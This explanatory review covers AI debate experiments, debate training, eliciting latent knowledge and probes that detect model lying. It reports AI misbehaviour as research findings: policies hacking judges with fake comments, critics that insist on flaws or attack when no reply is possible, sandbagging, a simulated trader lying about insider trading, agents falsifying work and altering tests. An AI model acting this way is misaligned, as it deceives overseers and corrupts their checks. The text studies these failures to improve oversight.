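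This is good evidence that the debates corrected some mistakes, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is unimpressive. A group of this size guessing at random would score at least that high about 9% of the time. The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and finished nine points above it, but with so few people that final gap could easily be chance. Those who began with a false general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of them still chose the false statement. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and had no experts check them. One belief they counted as true, that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, is debatable.

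Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which may mean the benefit carried over, but the result was not significantly better than chance.

Combining several judges looked more promising. The researchers used existing answers to form 72 artificial groups of three people who had read the same debate. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With simple majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, about the same gain, so the weighting added little. Voting would be expected to improve accuracy somewhat. If three people are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 65% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy when most judges lean toward the wrong answer.

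Letting people discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion, though their confidence continued to rise. Discussion with two AI models did not help significantly either.

The results for AI judges varied more than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these judges could already answer many of the questions, so Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or false belief about each topic. Under these instructions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%, but it moved Claude Sonnet 4 further toward whichever belief it had been assigned. The instructions are a crude substitute for human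 beliefs because the researchers also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons. When a model kept its assigned belief, that may partly reflect how it resolved the conflicting instructions.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the judge lacked | Comparison | Did debate help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, both studies | Time to read the story | Quotes without arguments | No |
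| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The story | Consultant with an assigned answer | Yes |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | The story | Consultant with an assigned answer | No |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | Consultant with an assigned answer, or no help | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues, hidden texts | The text | Judge answering alone | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues, other tasks | Skill | Judge answering alone | Mixed |
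| Rahman and colleagues | Expert knowledge | Consultant | Yes |
| Elasky and colleagues | Skill | Proposer defending its own solution | In three of five pairs |
| Carro and colleagues, people | Expert knowledge | Their own earlier answers | Yes |
| Carro and colleagues, AI judges | Often very little | Their own earlier answers | Mixed |

Hidden texts explain much of the pattern. They ensure that the debaters know something the judge does not, and quotes from them give the judge evidence to rely on. Parrish and colleagues gave quotes to both groups and arguments to only one, so the arguments had less to add. Because the strongest results for debate depend on hidden texts, they are hard to apply to a future system whose advantage is better reasoning, where there may be no quotation that settles the question.

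Elasky and colleagues found that the critic has to judge answers better than the judge does, which fits several of the other studies. Khan and colleagues' judges could do little better than guess without help, so they had a lot to gain, whereas Carro and colleagues' AI judges often knew the answer already. But Kenton and colleagues found that without hidden information, debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, and Gemma-3-4B's result looks similar. A very weak judge may be unable to check the arguments it reads. People did benefit, although they presumably knew much less about these topics than Claude Opus 4.5, so whether the judge checks the arguments may matter as much as the size of the gap between judge and debaters.

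Comparing debate with a consultant who is assigned an answer can also make debate look better than it is. A judge who believes everything the consultant says will be right 50% of the time if researchers assign the wrong answer half the time. If the consultant instead chooses an answer and picks the right one 80% of the time, the same judge will be right 80% of the time. An assigned consultant is a reasonable model of a system that is trying to deceive, but a poor model of one that usually answers correctly.

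Consultancy also gives the judge only one side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) therefore included a version with two consultants, who argued for opposite answers without responding to each other. On easier questions, judges were right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Most of the apparent benefit of debate thus came from hearing both sides, and the rebuttals added at most a few points.

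It is unclear whether arguing for the truth will remain an advantage as AI systems become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues found that the advantage grew with debaters' skill. But *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which human persuaders did significantly better when arguing for true claims than for false ones, while AI persuaders, which were more convincing overall, did not. Carro and colleagues found a related problem when three copies of the same AI model discussed a debate as judges. A judge that alone held the correct answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge that alone held the wrong answer. The pattern reversed when the judges were a mix of models with different assigned personas.

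## Debate as a training method

Debate was originally proposed as a way to train models, though most experiments have tested whether it helps a judge pick the right answer. Irving and colleagues called alignment "a training-time problem" because a model's behavior and incentives are hard to fix after training. They wanted to use the judge's verdicts as rewards, so that a model would learn to give answers that hold up against an opponent. They expected that a reward model would predict the verdict in most debates, as in RLHF, to save human time. They also recognized that training might be unstable, because two models that had both become honest might forget how to refute lies and then lose to the next dishonest variant.

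A judge must be much more reliable for training than for a one-off test, because the policy learns to produce whatever bad arguments the judge rewards.

### One training step

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe how Google DeepMind trained a model this way. One step works as follows:

1. The model receives a mathematics problem, reasons privately, and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
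2. The same model, with different instructions, reads the problem and the written solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model acts as the judge. It reads all of this and votes on whether the final answer is correct, eight separate times.
4. The solver's reward, $r$, is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is $1 - r$. If six of the eight votes go to the solver, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.
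5. The training algorithm makes well-rewarded text more likely. About half of the examples train the model as a solver and half as a critic. The judge is frozen, meaning that its parameters never change.

In each debate, the algorithm picks one turn at random and samples several versions of it. It can then compare, for example, several critiques of the same solution.

After training, developers keep only the model's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They can tolerate a critic that lies, as long as the solutions become more accurate. In this version, people write the rules of the debate and audit the results, and no longer judge individual answers.

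### The first trained debaters

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained debaters, but this did not make judges significantly more accurate. The first success was *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, in which Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to argue about stories hidden from the judge, using a version of DPO that accounts for the judge's confidence. Training the debaters made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, although the training never used the correct answers. Training a single consultant to persuade the judge did not produce this gain. The debaters learned to quote almost twice as much from the story, while the consultants increasingly repeated themselves. But the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the study could not show whether debate teaches a model to find better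 answers itself.

### The DeepMind experiment

Kenton's team let the model being trained choose its own answers. That model was in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a new model might surpass an older one that supervises its training. The team used the correct answers only to measure results, except in a comparison run that used them as the reward.

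| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution (ordinary RLAIF) | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees a critique (debate) | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Training on true answers shows roughly how well the policy could have done with a perfect judge. Debate closed 45% of the gap between that level and ordinary RLAIF:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

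This figure is sensitive to small changes because it is a ratio of two small differences. The researchers ran RLAIF three times and debate four times, but trained on true answers only once. Debate's share would have been 37% if that run had peaked one percentage point higher, or 24% if debate had peaked one point lower.

After the peak, accuracy under RLAIF fell while rewards kept rising, but accuracy with debate leveled off near its highest point. This difference matters more than the peak itself because developers mostly need AI judges for tasks that have no answer key, where they would see the rising rewards but not when accuracy peaks, and so could not stop training at the right moment.

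To find out whether the policy was fooling the judge, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the verdicts and the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \left(\frac{k}{C} - \frac{m}{W}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\,W}{A\,R}}$$

The judge accepts $k$ of the $C$ correct solutions and $m$ of the $W$ wrong ones. In total, it accepts $A$ solutions and rejects $R$. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has an MCC of about 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of the correct ones and 5 of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.75 and the MCC is 0.73. If the policy learns to make everything look convincing, the judge might accept all 75 correct solutions and 20 of the 25 wrong ones. The average reward rises to 0.95 although the solutions are no better, and the MCC falls to 0.40. In the experiment,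 the MCC fell steadily under RLAIF and stayed stable for much longer with debate.

The RLAIF policy used crude tricks, adding comments to its solutions as if the judge or an opponent had written them. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The policy trained with debate did not start adding such comments, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

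When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, a critique alone protected it less well. Letting the solver reply to the critique raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge. In another test, they instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction with or without a critic, and accuracy again peaked higher with debate. But ignoring an instruction is probably much easier than unlearning a bad goal acquired in earlier training.

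### Critics that win without being right

The critic can hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge was biased toward long text. Accuracy collapsed. If the critic always wins, correct and incorrect solutions earn the same reward, so the solver has nothing to learn from. The team therefore penalized critiques that exceeded 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and all three limits kept training stable. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

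Even with the limit, the critics were not honest. Their usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but they received more reward when the solver lost, and by late in training they rarely conceded. Some of their objections identified steps the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton found critics using bold type and capital letters to insist that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

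Wells and colleagues (2026) saw a worse version of this in a similar project around the same time. The solver's solutions improved during training, and with a weak judge they became more accurate than those of a model trained without a critic. But the critic learned to harshly condemn every solution, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In longer debates, the critic first agreed that a solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

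Solutions can improve even with such a bad judge because the training algorithm compares several solutions to the same problem. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but they still get a higher average reward than incorrect ones.

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class |
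| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same model as the policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | Competition questions from MATH, most of which the policy could already solve | Harder competition questions |
| Limit on critiques | 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |
| Accuracy of solutions | Rose | Rose, then stayed near its peak |
| Judge's verdicts | Got worse | Stayed stable for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues emphasize that their problems left the policy more room to improve as both solver and critic. The word limit seems to have mattered at least as much, since debate failed without it in their early runs. The two projects differ in too many ways to separate these explanations, and Wells and colleagues reported only one run of each setup.

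Another possible defense is a panel of different judges, because a single trick is less likely to fool them all. When Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven AI judges, none significantly improved accuracy. But the researchers did not train the debaters, so they did not test whether a panel is harder to hack.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting those that did best before a judge. On programming problems and formal proofs, adding a critic reduced judge hacking and made the selected solutions more accurate, but choosing the strongest critiques did not measurably improve results further. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, critics that did not learn alongside the solver worked no better than ordinary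 RLAIF.

Arcadia's method may understate the value of training the critic because it treats each problem separately. In real training, a policy can discover a trick that works on every problem, and a fixed critic may never expose it. Arcadia also used only 28 problems, and DeepMind gave few details of its runs, so whether the critic needs training is still an open question. If an untrained critic is good enough, developers could add one to ordinary RLAIF and avoid most of the difficulty of training two opponents.

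### Prover-estimator debate

Limiting the critic's words does not help against obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither side can find. Beth Barnes reported in *Debate update* (2020) that, in experiments with people, dishonest debaters could often build such arguments. Suppose $x$ is the product of two enormous prime numbers. Both debaters can quickly test whether $x$ is prime and learn that it is not, but finding its factors would take far too long. Alice claims that $x$ is prime. She splits the numbers from 2 to the square root of $x$ into ten ranges and claims of each one that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, and in ordinary debate Bob would have to guess which.

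Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, remove the need for Bob to guess. Alice, the prover, still splits the claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part. After several rounds, a human judge decides whether the last claim is true. Alice's reward in this final round is

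$$a \times (t - p)$$

where $p$ is Bob's probability and $t$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Alice sets $a$ to 1 if she thinks $p$ is too low, $-1$ if she thinks it is too high, and 0 if she thinks it is about right. Bob's reward is the negative of hers. Earlier rounds use a similar formula to check whether Bob's new probabilities agree with his previous one.

In the example, Bob can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. Suppose a judge could check whether the range Alice picks contains one. If she says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, which averages to zero. Saying that it is too high also averages to zero. She could gain on average only by knowing where the factor is, and neither she nor Bob knows that.

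This protection makes some honest arguments harder to defend. If $x$ is prime, a dishonest Bob can say 90% for each range and insist that one of the ten contains a factor. Alice can then gain only 0.1 on the range she picks, because Bob has spread his lie across all ten. The protocol therefore works best for stable arguments, in which small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each part has at most probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$.

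For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of these positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which makes $\rho$ equal to 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority changes is at most 20%. In a proof with 100 essential steps, $\rho$ is 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could add up to complete doubt about the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the protocol will reject a correct argument if it is not stable enough.

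In comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the mathematics but thought it should not much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. Barnes had wanted a way to tell honest but fragile arguments from dishonest ones, but this protocol treats both as unreliable. Irving agreed. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects a faulty definition of stability that had undermined the main theorem.

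In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play this game. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions about long stories, using larger AI models in place of the human judge. The theory assumes that the estimator gives sensible probabilities, that the prover splits claims coherently and exploits the estimator's mistakes, and that the final verdict is reliable. None of these assumptions held. Training did not reliably improve the estimator's probabilities, and in a sample debate they stayed near 50% even though the model had been given the story. The prover's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support. Its rewards stayed mostly at or below zero, and training barely changed its behavior. The final verdicts were noisy.

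Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, but their evidence is weak. The models were small and the debates short, and training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days. The prover hardly changed, so it had not learned to exploit anything, and the experiment mainly shows that these models could not play the game. It also did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol is meant to solve. Guan and Hou do not consider the result a refutation.

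### How far debate training has spread

The history of debate training is easy to trace because its versions share researchers. Irving helped invent both the original game and the prover-estimator version, and Jonah Brown-Cohen worked on that version and on DeepMind's 2026 experiment. Researchers still pursue debate for its original purpose of supervising systems more capable than their judges.

Debate has become an established research method, but it is not known to be standard in production. Brown-Cohen and Kenton present DeepMind's work as ongoing research and do not mention any released Gemini model trained with debate. Arcadia predicts that AI companies will increasingly train with such methods. Without evidence that any company has used debate to train a released model, debate belongs at the lowest level of adoption, below AI judges and automated code reviewers.

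Slower training may be one reason companies have not switched to debate. DeepMind had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so debate took longer to reach its peak performance. Companies also have little reason to use debate for mathematics, because training on true answers gives better results. Debate would be more valuable for tasks without an answer key, such as writing code that is easy to maintain, but nobody knows yet whether the benefits carry over. It also works only if both players are trying to win, and models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge.

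Brown-Cohen and Kenton would use debate mainly to catch mistakes in the reward before they shape a model. For example, a coding agent might earn a high reward by altering the tests its code has to pass. If the judge misses this often enough, the agent may learn to get around its users' intentions in other tasks too. A critic that catches some of these cases would be useful even if debate never produces honest answers to questions far beyond human ability.

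## Eliciting latent knowledge and the search for truth probes

Debate relies on an opponent to bring out what a model has left unsaid. Research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) aims to get that information from the model directly, including facts that no judge could check. Most experiments inspired by this problem address an easier version, in which researchers train probes to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true or, more recently, whether the model is lying.

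### Two reporters that fit the same data

Christiano and colleagues set their example of camera tampering in a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's robot arms, trapdoors and other machinery in ways too complicated for the owners to follow. A model called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show, and the owners choose actions whose forecast video looks good. Some of those actions let a thief take the diamond and cover the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still in place. The predictor's forecast accounts for the screen, but the owners see only a diamond in the video.

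The obvious remedy is to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The owners train it on cases they can check, but two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. The direct translator gives the answer represented in the predictor's activations, while the human simulator gives the answer a person watching the video would believe.

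| Case | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | "No" | "No" |
| A thief uses a screen whose edge is visible | No | "No" | "No" |
| A thief uses a perfect screen | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The owners can label only the first three cases correctly. More examples like these would not help, because both reporters would answer them all correctly. The fourth case would distinguish the reporters, but the owners would label it "yes" and reward the wrong reporter.

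They could instead ask someone who operates the vault and knows about the screen to label the data. That would rule out a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates the operator, who will miss some cleverer trick. AI assistants could help people investigate further, but a reporter could then imitate the assisted people. In the worst case, there is always some tampering that even the best-informed labeler lacks the computing power to detect.

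Another approach is to favor the simpler or faster reporter, hoping it will be the honest one. This fails if the predictor is much more complicated than a person's understanding of the vault. The predictor might represent the vault in terms that have no counterpart in human thought, so that finding "the diamond" in its activations takes a long translation. A reporter that imitates a person could then be simpler or faster than an honest one. ARC considers translating between an AI's model of the world and a human's to be the core difficulty.

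In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest for training strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), offering $5,000 to $50,000 per prize. A proposal could win without solving ELK if it overcame every counterexample published so far. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. It described counterexamples to all the main families of proposals.

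One family of proposals used a series of thefts in which the screen goes up faster each time, until it is too fast for the camera. The direct translator's answers barely change from one theft to the next, but the human simulator suddenly switches from "gone" to "there". Training could therefore penalize sudden changes. However, the predictor might store facts in something like sentences, where inserting "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. An honest reporter would then have to change its answers suddenly. After the contest, Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, put the chance of a worst-case solution at about one in three.

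### How a linear probe works

Experimenters mostly set the worst case aside and ask what they can read from the models they have. Their usual tool is the linear probe, a very simple kind of reporter. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives the standard formula:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and $b$, and uses $\sigma$ to turn the sum into a probability. Real layers have thousands of activations, but suppose one had only three, with values of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −1, and $b$ = 0.1. The sum would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.9, and the probe would give a 71% probability that the statement is true.

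Researchers train the probe by adjusting $w$ and $b$ on labeled examples, leaving the language model unchanged. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. If true statements lie further along it than false ones, researchers call it a truth direction. But the labels come from people, so the probe could learn what people believe rather than what is true, as the reporter in the vault example could.

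### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* by training a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It runs both through the model and records the activations. It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

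$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence loss is small when at least one of them is close to zero. For the question about cats, the losses might be as follows:

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
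| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Without the confidence loss, the probe could answer 0.5 to everything. CCS chooses an answer by averaging $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which gives 0.7 in the first row, so the answer is "yes". The last two rows have the same loss but opposite answers, so the method sorts statements into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever labeling gave the higher accuracy.

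"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on ten datasets, including film reviews and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. CCS was also about half as sensitive to prompt wording as asking directly.

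For ELK, it matters more whether a probe still works when the model's answers are wrong. Burns and colleagues tested this by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, most of the other models were not misled, and correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models' behavior, so the unfamiliar prompt may simply have confused UnifiedQA. The experiments did not include deliberate lying.

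A simpler method did nearly as well, reaching 70.1%. It found the direction in which the differences between the two activations in each pair varied most. Its result suggests that most of the benefit came from the paired texts and not from the two losses.

### Other features that pass for truth

The argument for CCS assumes that few other features of a text behave like truth under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can behave this way. For example, a probe could set $p^+$ to 1 and $p^-$ to 0 if the question contains the word "banana", and do the reverse otherwise. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so both losses are zero even though the probe has nothing to do with truth.

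The proof shows that such probes exist but doesn't show that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS was no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. In many of the 50 runs, it perfectly separated prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

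In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of Alice, an expert whom everyone agrees with, on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes learned Alice's opinion. This is close to the human simulator in the vault, since the method found a person's belief, which was more prominent in the activations than the right answer. The effect was weaker in a model trained to follow instructions, where it was similarly clear only when Alice repeated the opinion several times. But real text is full of opinions, and neither loss favors truth over them.

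### Models that make errors on cue

Mallen and colleagues built a test that resembles ELK more closely. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In arithmetic, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it should accept 12 + 35 = 57 and reject 12 + 35 = 47.

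In the hardest test, they trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest ones. Alice's easy questions stand for cases that people can check, and Bob's hard ones for cases that people can't check and the model answers incorrectly. They measured the result with AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score false statements higher than true ones.

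A probe that had learned to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and one that had learned the truth from Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best probe in the test, which used labels and paired texts, scored 0.79. It therefore recovered about 75% of the gap:

$$\frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} \approx 0.75$$

CCS recovered 54% when it was trained on Alice's easy questions. Because CCS doesn't need labels, it should be able to learn from every question, including those nobody can check, but it recovered only 15% when trained that way.

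Accuracy also depended on the layer. The output of probes on middle layers usually matched the truth, while the output of probes on later layers sometimes matched the answer the model was about to give. A model can evidently represent the right answer partway through its computation and still output a wrong one.

These models may be easier to probe than a naturally dishonest one. The best probe recovered 76% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues added the errors with a light form of fine-tuning, but 69% when they retrained all the parameters in the same group of models. The test also leaves out ELK's main difficulty, because Alice's answers were both true and what people would have believed, so the probes could have learned either property.

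### Probes for strategic deception

A false answer may be an honest mistake, so Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, looked for signs that a model intends to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, describe how the 2025 team trained that probe. The team instructed the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then supplied the start of a simple factual statement, such as one about the blue whale, as if the model had written it. The words were the same under both instructions, and the probe learned to tell which instruction the model had received. It ignored the last five tokens of each statement, which often determine whether the statement is true.

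Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then applied the probe to much more elaborate deception. In one scenario, the model plays a stock trader that has acted on an illegal tip, and its boss asks whether it had inside information. In another, it deliberately underperforms on a safety test. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 across the tests. That is remarkable for a probe trained on trivial facts, but it also gave high scores to some honest answers.

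The results did not carry over well to other tests and models. Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. The probe scored 0.518 at detecting deliberate underperformance, barely better than guessing, and 0.374 on questions that gave the model a reason to contradict facts it knew. Across 2,000 probes they trained with different settings, the wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer only 2.7%.

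The researchers therefore wrote instructions for specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. On the questions that rewarded contradicting known facts, a probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697. Across ten tests, the best specialized probe for each test beat the original by 0.108 on average. This overstates the improvement, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its score on that test, and the best of many probes will score well partly by luck.

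When they instead trained probes on part of a test and applied them to the rest, nine of the ten scored at least 0.993. So the activations contain something that distinguishes deceptive answers from honest ones within each test. Finding a probe that works on kinds of deception absent from its training data is much harder.

A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly in practice. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that looks for falsified work by AI agents. But when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary material, the probe caught only 18.9% of the falsifications. If 100 out of 100,000 pieces of work were falsified, a probe with those rates would catch about 19 and raise about 1,000 false alarms. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that produce too many false alarms to be practical.

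### What the probes are detecting

A probe can learn anything that differs between its two groups of training examples. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what eight earlier probes had learned. They told three models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers, half from these characters and half from the models' usual assistant persona.

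Most of the probes distinguished the characters' false answers from the assistant's true ones. But the two kinds of answer followed different prompts, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character. When the researchers placed both kinds after the character's prompt, several probes failed. In another test, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. Most of the probes scored the wrong answer higher.

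The table gives the AUROC for five probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Two are from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who also trained a probe on role-play. Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained theirs on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt, and Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained theirs on the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?"

| Probe | Characters and assistant, different prompts | Both after the character's prompt | Correct answer breaks a formatting rule |
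|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney and colleagues | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Cundy and Gleave | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Many of the probes had apparently learned to detect whether the model was following instructions, which usually goes together with honesty. To break this link, von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on simple facts and added questions for which the prompt demanded the wrong answer. Its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising because they designed the training data to prevent that mistake, so the results with characters are better evidence. Still, on Gemma 4, Cooney and colleagues' probe passed all the tests for known confusions but scored only 0.171 when both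 kinds of answer followed the character's prompt. Other confusions must therefore remain, and the new probe may have some of its own.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* supports the same remedy. When the model answered falsely, probes trained only on cases in which it did as it was told scored near zero at the last layer, which means they followed its output almost perfectly. Probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive cases scored 1.000, even for a model that had learned to answer falsely through reinforcement learning.

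Further training of the model may also break a probe. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) argues that in ordinary reinforcement learning, it will be harder for models to hide from probes than from monitors that read their output, because suppressing internal information tends to make models less capable. But a probe can fail even when the model isn't hiding anything. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites an experiment on four models that underwent reinforcement learning with no reward for fooling probes. The probes' average AUROC outside their training domain still fell to 0.376.

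### The difficulty of labeling beliefs

All these scores depend on researchers knowing which answers are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers often do not know this. They question a test from the 2025 paper on strategic deception, which Chughtai co-wrote. In this insider-trading scenario, researchers tell the model to play a trading bot with an elaborate background. If the model lies to its boss in the story, it may be trying to deceive someone, or it may be writing fiction for a user who knows it is fiction.

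In one popular honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether a secure facility has had a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered falsely, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would most likely write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

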